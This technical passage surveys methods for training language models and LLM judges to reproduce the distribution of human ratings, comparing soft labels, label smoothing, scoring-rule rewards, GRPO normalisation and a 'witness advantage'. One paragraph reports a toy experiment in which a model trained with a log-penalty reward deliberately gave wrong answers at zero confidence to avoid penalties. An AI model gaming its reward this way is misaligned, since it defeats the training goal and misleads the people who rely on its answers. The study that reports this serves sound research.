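Suppose m people rate an item, q_k is the share who chose answer k, and p_k is the model's probability for that answer. A developer could train on every rating separately, train on the soft label, or minimise the KL divergence from the raters' shares. The three losses are almost identical:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_{y_j} \;=\; -\sum_k q_k\log p_k \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

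The left-hand side is the log score averaged over the individual ratings. Answer k appears in that sum mq_k times, which gives the middle expression, the cross-entropy with the soft label. On the right, H(q) is the entropy of the ratings, which training can't change. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the KL divergence, which is zero only when p equals q.

Training on the majority label uses a different loss, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular answer. For the ten-rater reply, the model's next-token probabilities gave the majority rating 65% and its stated percentages gave it 40%. With the soft label, the cross-entropy is 2.86 bits for the next-token probabilities and 2.13 for the stated percentages, which were much closer to the raters' distribution. With the majority label, the next-token probabilities have the lower loss, at 0.62 bits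 compared with 1.32.

If a dataset keeps only the majority vote, hiring more raters moves its labels further from the distribution of ratings. Suppose that for each of thousands of similar items, 60% of people would choose label A and 40% would choose B. With one rater per item, 60% of the labels are A, and a model that can't tell the items apart learns to give A a probability of 60%. With majority votes, the share of A labels rises to 65% for three raters per item, 68% for five and 98% for 101.

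The direction of the KL divergence matters less than some researchers suggest. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, reject the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), because they believe it is lowest when the model is certain of one answer. That can happen only if the model is too limited to reproduce the shares of human ratings. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that is certain of the first answer has a reverse divergence of 0.74 bits, while a model that matches the shares exactly has a divergence of zero. A better reason to prefer the forward direction is that a developer can minimise it using single ratings, but needs the shares themselves to calculate the reverse.

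Losses with the same optimum can still produce different models. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared two ways of training an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images that about 50 people each labelled. One method used soft labels, and the other drew one person's vote for each image at the start of every pass through the data, which gives the same loss on average but adds noise where people disagree. With only five votes per image, the log loss against the full human distribution was 0.560 for drawn votes and 0.586 for soft labels. With all the votes, both methods reached about 0.51, while training on the majority label gave 0.73. Changing the labels may make a handful of votes harder to memorise, as the loss rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept each drawn vote for 50 passes. The five-vote comparison rests on five runs with images, so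 it is only a reason to try drawn votes on sparse text ratings.

### Label smoothing as a control

Models trained on majority labels are overconfident, so any softer target might bring them closer to people. To find out whether the ratings themselves help, researchers need a control that softens the target without them. Label smoothing does this by taking a fixed amount of probability, α, from the majority label and spreading it evenly over all K answers:

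$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[k=\text{majority}] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With α = 0.3, the target for the reply rated by ten people assigns 76% to rating 4 and 6% to each other rating. Rating 5, which three people chose, gets the same 6% as rating 3, which nobody chose.

Kohli (2026) ran this control on ChaosNLI in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Kohli trained DeBERTa, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 items with 100 ratings each. The table gives results on held-out items, split into thirds by how much raters disagreed.

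| Training target | KL, all items | KL, clearest third | KL, most contested third | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.158 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.45 |
| Soft label | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.64 |

The best smoothing setting, α = 0.2, had a KL divergence of 0.175, more than halfway from the majority label's score to the soft label's. A good part of the benefit of soft labels therefore comes from softening alone, which needs no additional ratings. But smoothing didn't help the model recognise which items divide people. Heavy smoothing beat the soft label on the most contested items but had more than twice the soft label's error on the clearest ones. The soft label's advantage also held when Kohli trained on 80 of the raters and tested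 against the other 20.

Singh and colleagues found smaller gains over training on the majority label. KL divergence fell by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness ratings and 32% on difficult pictures from CIFAR-10H. (The paper's summary gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for the pictures alone.) Accuracy didn't fall significantly on any of the three. The correlation with human entropy on ChaosNLI was only 0.28, compared with Kohli's 0.64. One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a frozen text model, while Kohli retrained the whole network.

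### When the order of the ratings matters

Cross-entropy treats the ratings 1 to 5 as five unrelated labels. Suppose a rater gives a 4, and two models each assign that rating a probability of 50%. The first model assigns 35% to rating 3 and 5% to each of the others, while the second swaps the probabilities of ratings 1 and 3. Cross-entropy is 1 bit for both. The ranked probability score, which compares cumulative shares, is 0.22 for the first model and 0.49 for the second.

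With dozens of ratings per item, the choice between the two losses makes little difference, since both have the human distribution as their optimum. With one or two ratings per item, the order of the scale is useful information, because someone who gave a 4 was probably closer to giving a 3 than a 1. An ordinal loss is therefore most useful when ratings are scarce, or when large errors matter more to the user than small ones. The ranked probability score is a safe choice because it is a proper scoring rule. For ordered scales, Kohli also suggests smoothing that gives more probability to nearby ratings. This changes the optimum, and for the reply with ten raters it would put probability on a rating of 3, which nobody chose.

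Many developers average the ratings, which hides disagreement and, as *LLM-Rubric* (2025) notes, assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. *ORCA* (2025) studies judges for answers to questions about audio. One version is trained only on the mean rating and can't estimate how much raters vary. Another treats the five ratings as unordered classes and has to learn their order from the data.

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, attributes much of the miscalibration on subjective tasks to training on an average rating, a few coarse classes or a yes-or-no label. It proposes training on the full distribution of ratings instead. Across several subjective tasks, this brought models closer to the raters, with equal or better predictive performance. It also greatly reduced the need for post-hoc calibration.

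Kohli's experiments support that last claim. Fitting a temperature after soft-label training lowered the models' KL divergence only from 0.135 to 0.127, so there was little left to correct. A later correction can also do harm if it uses the wrong target. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), temperature scaling cut the main model's expected calibration error from 0.193 to 0.079 but moved the model further from the annotators, raising the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.490 to 0.528. The same step moved two simpler models closer to the annotators.

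### Training an LLM judge on split votes

To train a language model on soft labels, a developer shows the model an item, reads the next-token probabilities of the possible answers and computes the loss on those alone. Moral judgements were an early test. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of real-life dilemmas with many people's verdicts, recommended scoring models against soft labels and using an output layer that can distinguish "people split 60/40" from "the split is unclear". Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this collection. On pairs of actions, where people chose the less ethical one, cross-entropy fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.68–0.70. Always answering 50/50 would score 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms), and two of the three fine-tuned models did slightly worse.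 The gains were larger on longer anecdotes, where Llama's loss fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, developed a fuller method for LLM judges. Their loss has two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q'\,\|\,p) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\log p_{\text{majority}})$$

In the first part, q′ is an altered copy of the raters' shares. Before each update, an algorithm moves the shares in five small steps towards values that increase the model's loss the most, keeping them within a set distance of the originals. The model then trains on the altered shares, which is meant to stop it from fitting chance variation in a small panel's ratings too closely. The second part is ordinary training on the majority label, added for stability.

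Both additions affect the optimum. Without the altered shares, the loss is a cross-entropy with a blend of the soft label and the majority label. At α = 0.8, which worked best, the optimum for an item that splits raters 60/40 puts 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2, or 68%, on the majority answer. The altered shares counteract this. If the algorithm always found the worst shares within a distance of 0.25, the largest the researchers tried, the optimum for that item would return to about 60%. But if all the raters chose the same one of two answers, the optimum would put 93% on that answer instead of 100%. The algorithm only approximates this search with five small steps, so the actual effect is probably weaker.

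The table shows the KL divergence for Qwen2.5 7B. The first two datasets cover language inference and have five raters per item. SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, and MT-Bench contains votes between two chatbots' replies, with only one voter for some pairs.

| Dataset | Majority label only | Both parts, original shares | Both parts, altered shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
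| MNLI | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| SummEval | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 |
| MT-Bench | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The soft labels produced nearly all of the gain on the language-inference data. They produced almost none on MT-Bench, presumably because a soft label from one person is the same as a hard label, and the gain there came from altering the shares. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this step with label smoothing, so it may have helped mainly by making the model less confident on every item. They also point out that when the judge writes an explanation, it justifies one sampled rating, not the distribution.

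### Spectrum Tuning: many draws from one source

Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced along with the Spectrum Suite, needs no soft labels. It trains on individual answers from a wide range of sources, including survey responses, hate-speech ratings, film ratings and draws from a deck of cards. Each training example is built in four steps:

1. Take a description of one source, such as a particular person's answers to a survey, and a set of that source's answers, each with its question if it has one.
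2. Shuffle the answers and put them one after another in a single text, below the description. In a fifth of the examples, leave the description out.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the answers only, and not on the description or the questions.
4. Go through the data just once, so that the model can't memorise individual answers.

For the first answer, the model has only the description, so its best prediction is the overall distribution of answers that fit the description. For each later answer, it can also use the previous answers, so its best prediction narrows to suit the particular person or process that gave them.

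Sorensen and colleagues trained their three base models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) on about 39,000 such texts, then tested them on sources not in the training data. On the seven datasets used earlier to compare base and instruction-tuned models, the Spectrum-tuned models had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, worse in one and about the same in the rest. Some of the largest gains were on the artificial urn task. On survey questions from many countries, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but didn't improve for Qwen.

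Spectrum Tuning's clearest gain over the base models was in the probability placed on valid answers, which rose from about half to more than 90%. It also had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons when predicting a particular person's or process's next choice from earlier ones, though the accuracy of the top answer was mostly unchanged. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) used an early version of the method to predict individual raters in a shared task on annotator disagreement.

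Further tests by Sorensen and colleagues suggest which parts of the training method matter. Computing the loss on the first answer alone gave a divergence of 0.067, so the later answers aren't needed to match a population, although they do help the model adapt to one person. Training on a tenth of the data gave 0.086, no better than the base models. When they started from the instruction-tuned versions, the divergence again fell to 0.069. A fairly short round of training on varied human answers therefore seems able to reverse most of what ordinary post-training does to a model's answer distributions.

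### Calibration Fine-Tuning: practice with random numbers

Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models struggle to sample even from a distribution that the prompt spells out. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to do this better. Every training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters, so the data can be generated automatically and contain no human ratings.

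They tested two versions of the training. The soft version computes the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the answer should be 12 with probability 50%, 15 with probability 30% and 20 with probability 20%, and each digit is one token. The first token should then be "1" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time. After a "1", the next token should be "2" 62.5% of the time (0.5/0.8) and "5" 37.5% of the time. The loss is the KL divergence from these targets at each step. The hard version samples complete answers from the distribution and trains on them as ordinary text, drawing new samples each time a prompt comes up.

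On 12 types of distribution absent from the training data, both versions typically cut the Wasserstein distance from the target to between a quarter and a half of its original value. The hard version used about ten times as many training steps, but the two versions did not differ significantly when the number of steps was equal. This fits the equation for the three losses, since drawn answers and exact probabilities have the same optimum.

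Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. The researchers asked each model 100 times for a random city, animal or food, among other things. With the soft version, the share of distinct answers rose from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B and from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B. The share rose for 8 of the 12 models but fell for both Llama models and the smallest Qwen. Results were mixed when models had to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters A to D. Several models also produced fewer usable questions after the soft version.

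This training can teach a model to sample from a distribution, but not what people think. If a model predicts that 90% of people would prefer a reply when only 60% would, it could learn to sample faithfully from the wrong split. Models used as judges or simulated respondents would therefore also need training on human answers.

### How many ratings this training needs

As with reward models, one rating per item is enough in principle if there are many similar items, but each item needs more ratings when there are few. Kohli measured this by training on random subsets of the 100 raters. The table shows how much of the improvement from the majority label to the full soft label each subset achieved.

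| Raters per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The KL divergence depends mostly on the share for the most popular answer, which a few raters are enough to estimate. Entropy depends more on the rarer answers. A developer who wants a close match on average might therefore stop at ten raters, while one who wants to find the contested items needs 20 to 50. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Kohli used all 100 raters' answers to decide when to stop training. They also don't establish how best to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. For example, 20,000 ratings could cover 2,000 items ten times each or 20,000 items once.

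Some researchers try to learn more from each rater instead. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) asked annotators a separate yes-or-no question about every label, so that one person could accept several.

### How the training can fail

With three raters per item, a question that splits people 60/40 gets a unanimous panel 28% of the time, and the soft label is then 100%. A large enough network can learn these accidents. A simple remedy is to add a small imaginary count, c, to each of the K answers before computing the shares:

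$$t_k = \frac{n_k + c}{n + Kc}$$

where n_k of the n raters chose answer k. With three possible answers and c = 1/3, three unanimous raters give a target of 83%, and a hundred give 99%. Unlike label smoothing, this correction fades as the evidence grows. When Kohli applied it to ten raters per item, the KL divergence was 0.137, practically the same as the 0.136 with a hundred raters.

Training a separate model for each annotator does not always work well. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) combined several models and compared training each one on a single annotator's labels with training each on a random draw from the pooled labels. One model per annotator worked well on some datasets, but it matched the annotators less closely than random draws did when the dataset had only three annotators, or when it had 670 who had each labelled a different part of it.

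The opposite failure is too little certainty on items where people agree. In Kohli's results, smoothing caused this failure but soft labels did not, and soft labels beat the majority label even on the clearest third of items. But the ChaosNLI items had already divided annotators, so that third is not equivalent to a set of unanimous items. A developer whose judge will mostly see easy cases should test it separately on such cases.

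Finally, the training can weaken a model's other abilities. Spectrum-tuned models performed about as well as their base models on general benchmarks but worse than the instruction-tuned versions, and they often failed to follow instructions such as "in five words". Calibration Fine-Tuning lowered most models' average scores on five short benchmarks. With the soft version, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for Qwen3 14B. Scores on school arithmetic fell most consistently. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on bare numbers, without written reasoning, taught the models to answer too briefly.

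The training updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, so a developer could load the adapter when the model has to judge or simulate people and remove it for everything else.

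## Reinforcement learning with rewards for matching people

Supervised training adjusts a model's probabilities towards answers that people have already given. Reinforcement learning scores whatever the model writes, so it can also train a judge to reason before stating a percentage, without examples of good reasoning. What the model learns depends on the reward. The most obvious reward, a point whenever the model agrees with a rater, trains it to give only the most common opinion.

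### Why rewarding agreement fails

Suppose a model rates the chatbot reply that ten people rated. It earns 1 if its rating equals that of a randomly chosen rater, and 0 otherwise. If p_k is the probability that the model answers k and q_k is the share of raters who chose k, the expected reward is

$$\sum_k p_k\,q_k$$

The expected exact-match reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Since 40% of raters gave a 4 and 30% gave a 5, moving probability from 5 to 4 always raises the expected reward, however much probability 4 already has. A model that always answers 4 gets an average reward of 0.40, while one that matches the raters' distribution exactly gets only 0.30. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in models that simulate survey respondents, and replaces the exact-match reward with one that compares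 answer frequencies within demographic groups.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same single ratings doesn't have this problem, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the raters' shares.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't solve it either. If the starting model favours neither answer and the penalty has weight β, the optimal RLHF policy gives A over B odds of e^((q_A − q_B)/β). With β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters becomes 88/12 in the model's answers. A β of 0.49 would reproduce the 60/40 split, but a 90/10 split needs a β of 0.36, so no single setting works for every item.

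### Rewarding a stated share

The remedy is simplest for a judge that states the share of people who prefer reply A. Let r be the share it states, and let y be 1 if one randomly chosen rater prefers A and 0 if that rater prefers B. The Brier reward is

$$1-(r-y)^2$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the judge's reward is 1 minus the Brier score. A judge that outputs 0.7 earns 0.91 when the rater prefers A and 0.51 when the rater prefers B, which averages 0.79. A judge that outputs 1 earns either 1 or 0, which averages 0.70. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so no output earns more on average than the true share. With many similar pairs, one yes-or-no vote per pair is therefore enough to train the judge to output 0.7 without being given the 70%.

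Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one output, which does no harm here because varying the stated share lowers the reward. If the true share is 0.7, a judge that states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half is right on average, but its average reward is 0.01 lower than if it always stated 0.7. Li and colleagues prove in *Judging with Confidence* that the best judge under this reward always states the true share, in a reply that the scoring program can read. They prove nearly the same for a log reward, which is the log score with its sign reversed. The log reward has no lower limit, so they treat stated shares below 0.001 as 0.001 and those above 0.999 as 0.999, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9.

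Both rewards are safe for this kind of judge because it has no control over the event it is forecasting. The log reward can fail when a model also chooses the answer to which its confidence refers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studied this for questions with correct answers. Its reward, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out, is

$$c-(s-c)^2$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the model's stated confidence. A model with a chance p of being right, and which says so, expects to earn p², so a better answer always earns more. If a log penalty replaces the squared one, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right expects to earn about −0.31. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In a toy experiment, the model trained with the log version quickly learned to do this on nearly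 every question, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with the Brier version was right 34% of the time.

If the "correct" answer is one random rater's choice, the Brier version teaches a model to name the most popular answer and state its share. With two options, that share gives the whole distribution. But on the ten-rater reply, the model would say "4, with 40% confidence", which leaves out how the other 60% of raters were split.

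### Fifty thousand votes, spent in two ways

Li and colleagues used these rewards to compare two ways of using the same number of votes. They took pairs of chatbot replies from JudgeLM, a collection of prompts and replies. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and trained the judge to write the share as text. For reinforcement learning with GRPO, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. Both training sets also included a copy of every pair with the replies swapped and the label reversed. The test set had 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each.

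The table gives the mean squared error between the judge's share and the share of the ten votes, the rate of agreement with the majority, and the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: squared error | Agreement | ECE | Qwen 2.5 7B: squared error | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a share after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
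| Untrained, next-token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81.2% | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |
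| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both models. The error is still large. Gemma's squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Sampling noise in ten votes can account for at most 0.025 of that 0.076, so at least two thirds is the judge's own error.

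Li and colleagues conclude that many pairs with one vote each are more useful than few pairs with ten, because variety in the prompts matters more than precise labels. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes. It improved on the untrained model but did worse than when trained the same way on 50,000 single votes, which isolates the effect of the data. They don't report supervised fine-tuning on the 50,000 single votes. Cross-entropy on single votes has the same optimum as the Brier reward, so without that comparison the results don't establish that reinforcement learning is needed.

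The supervised judge's training may also have put it at a disadvantage. It learned to reproduce a number as text, with a loss that doesn't account for 0.6 being closer to 0.7 than 0.1 is. The Brier reward is higher when the judge's number is closer to the target.

### Reply order, other benchmarks and objective questions

A judge should give the same verdict when the order of the two replies is swapped. If it estimates that 70% of people prefer the second reply, its estimate for the reply in second place should be 30% after the swap. Untrained Qwen, asked to estimate this share without reasoning, kept the same verdict on 50% of pairs, and the sum of its two estimates differed from 100% by an average of 35 percentage points. Training with the Brier reward raised consistency to 90% and reduced the average gap to 10 points. For Gemma, consistency rose from 73% to 89% and the gap fell from 22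 points to 10. The swapped copies in the training data probably explain part of this, since supervised fine-tuning on similar copies also raised consistency, to 84% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen.

Two tests used votes from real people. In PandaLM, three people judged each of about 1,000 pairs of replies, and could call a tie. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The gain nearly disappears on the F1 score, which gives ties as much weight as wins for either reply. Gemma scored 0.622 and GPT-4 scored 0.618. Qwen agreed with the majority almost as often as Gemma, but its F1 was only 0.556. The trained judges may therefore have improved mainly on clear wins while handling ties poorly. The second test compared two versions of Gemma on 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots.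 The trained judges came closer to the overall share of votes for each version. However, a judge can get the overall share right while misjudging most single pairs, because its errors can cancel.

JudgeBench tests judges on pairs where one reply is objectively right, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The Brier-trained Gemma scored 46.6% and Qwen 44.9%, close to Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at 44.6%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the training does not harm objective judgement. But their comparison leaves out Gemma's and Qwen's scores before training, so it doesn't show whether the training lowered them.

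### Simulated voters and a simple rival

The main weakness of the study is that the votes for training and for the main test came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing seven personas. These included a safety advocate, someone who prizes brevity, and an everyday user, who came up 40% of the time. The spread in the votes therefore depends partly on the mix of personas the researchers chose. The results are good evidence that a Brier reward can teach a judge an unknown distribution from single votes, but they don't show that the judge's predicted vote shares match people's.

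Temperature scaling, which fits a single number to the untrained model's scores, also did well on Gemma. Its squared error was lower than that of supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 votes (0.0839 against 0.0972), and its ECE was lower than that of the Brier-trained judge (0.0827 against 0.0879). The ECE result matters less for human calibration, because Li and colleagues computed ECE against the majority label, which penalises even a perfect match to divided raters. Temperature scaling can't change which reply a judge prefers, so it left Gemma's agreement at 80.7%. On Qwen, the Brier-trained judge did better than temperature scaling on all three measures.

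### Which scoring rule to use

Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. A larger comparison found much less difference between the log and Brier rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using 7,076 yes-or-no questions. Like single votes, these data give only one observed result for each unknown probability. They compared five proper scoring rules, changing only the reward. On 965 new questions, the Brier-trained model had a Brier score of 0.1648 and the log-trained model 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. The Brier-trained model was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but the log-trained model had a lower ECE (0.043 against 0.057).

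Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and log runs, small differences in overall performance varied with the random seed. Only the reward that concentrates on errors near 50% clearly did worse. Its ECE was 0.095, not far below the untrained model's 0.110. A developer can therefore reasonably start with either the Brier or the log reward for a judge, but should be more careful with rules that ignore much of the scale.

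How GRPO normalizes rewards can matter more than the choice between these two rules. The original algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When each reward is based on a single vote, this division can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to state the true probability. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer A, and that half the judge's replies in a group state 0.7 and the other half state 1.

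| The rater's vote | How often | Brier reward for 0.7 | Brier reward for 1 | After dividing: 0.7 | After dividing: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.91 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 30% | 0.51 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.70 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Without the division, stating 0.7 is better because its large gain on B votes outweighs its small loss on A votes. The division makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the more frequent A votes push the judge towards 1. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to keep the training signal on the scoring rule's scale. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best forecast would have been a compromise between the truth and the starting model's forecast.

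### When a group of raters answers each question

Single votes give the right reward on average, but their noise can slow training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for models that recommend films, using Reddit requests that each drew replies from an average of 5.3 people. An existing method picks one of these people and rewards a model's list for including the films that person named. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the training signal, so the signal depended much more on whom the method picked than on how good the list was. In 55% of the comparisons, all the lists earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

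The researchers then scored every list against the films named by anyone who replied. Across seven models and three datasets, training took 25% to 53% as many steps to reach the old method's level. The same change helped on ProtoQA, where about a hundred people answer each question. This reward doesn't match a distribution, because a film that one person named counts as much as a film that everyone named. When training a judge, averaging the Brier reward over all the available votes on a pair similarly removes the noise from drawing a single vote, and it leaves the expected reward unchanged.

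This is consistent with the finding that 50,000 single votes are better than 5,000 groups of ten. A team buying labels should probably spread them over many items, but if it already has several answers per item, it should use all of them in each update.

### Giving credit to single answers in a group

A judge can state a 60/40 split in one reply, but a simulated respondent has to answer A or B, so we can only tell whether its answers match people's by looking at many replies. GRPO seems well suited to this because it already samples a group of replies to each prompt. A developer could measure the total variation distance (TV) between the distribution of the group's answers and the target distribution, and give every reply in the group the same score based on that distance.

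But GRPO learns from the differences between rewards within a group. If all 64 replies score −0.2, the average is −0.2, and every reply has an advantage of zero. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to make this reward usable by splitting 256 replies into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. On most of the targets used in training, the median error was the same after training as before. The subgroup score also penalises sampling noise, so even a model that samples perfectly gets an imperfect score. For some targets, the reward favours a model that never gives the rarest answers.

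Their solution gives each reply its own credit. It starts from the squared distance between the model's probabilities, p(x), and the target shares, q(x):

$$D = \sum_x \big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2$$

To shrink D as fast as possible, training should move the model's weights in the direction

$$-\nabla D = \sum_x 2\big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,\nabla p(x)$$

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Reinforcement learning raises the log probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, A(x). Answer x comes up with probability p(x), so the average update is

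$$\sum_x p(x)\,A(x)\,\nabla\log p(x) = \sum_x A(x)\,\nabla p(x)$$

The two expressions are equal if A(x) = 2(q(x) − p(x)). The model's true probability p(x) is usually unknown, so Arabi and colleagues estimate it from the other replies in the group. Reply i, with answer x_i, then gets the *witness advantage*

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where the last term is the share of the other replies that gave the same answer. The name comes from the witness function, a statistical term for the function that shows where two distributions differ. Reply i is left out of the count because it always agrees with itself. Including it would make every answer look more common than it is, and would push the model towards fewer answers.

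Take the ten-rater reply and a group of six ratings from a model: 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1.

| Model's rating | Target share | Share among the other five | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (four times) | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 5 (once) | 0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| 1 (once) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Raters choose 4 most often, but the model gives it more often than they do, so training makes it less likely. An exact-match reward would have made it more likely. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, introduces a small bias towards fewer distinct answers. With 64 replies in a group, this bias moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

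Arabi and colleagues always supplied the target shares, but the formula doesn't strictly need them. The target share enters it linearly, so a single rater's answer could replace it, as 1 if the rater chose x_i and 0 if not, and the average update would be the same. The reward would then differ from the failed exact-match reward only by subtracting the share of the other replies that gave the same answer. The researchers didn't test this version, which would be noisier but could be used with ordinary datasets that have one rating per item.

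### What the witness advantage achieved

In most of the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, had to draw from distributions described in the prompt. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 68% before training to 4% after.

Arabi and colleagues trained on 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as biased coins and Poisson counts, and tested on 100 targets from five other families. The table gives the median excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. Excess TV is zero for a perfect sampler but slightly understates a poor sampler's true distance from the target. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

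| Method | Excess TV on unseen families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Sampling from percentages the model writes out | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 36% of the error on unseen families, and supervised cross-entropy removed 31%. On new settings of the families used in training, cross-entropy was closer to the target, with an excess TV of 0.094 compared with 0.161 for the witness advantage (excluding one family with many rare outcomes). Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage in preserving the model's other abilities, while cross-entropy lowered scores by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval.

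Much of that damage may come from how the researchers ran the supervised training. They updated all the weights at five times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, and they didn't tune the set-up to preserve the model's abilities. They mention an earlier study that trained small adapters for at most 50 steps with a similar loss function and reported little change in chat quality. The table therefore doesn't show that supervised training on distributions has to damage a model.

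Training with simpler rewards helped to identify which parts of the method matter. One reward used only the sign of the witness advantage, which indicates whether an answer is too common or too rare but not by how much. It worked as well as the full version except on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median TV ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10. With 64 replies in a group, an answer with a target of 0.1% looks too rare whenever no other reply gives it, so the sign reward raises its probability until it reaches about 1.1%. Rewarding varied answers without reference to the target was worse than no training, raising excess TV from 0.477 to 0.663 on the training targets.

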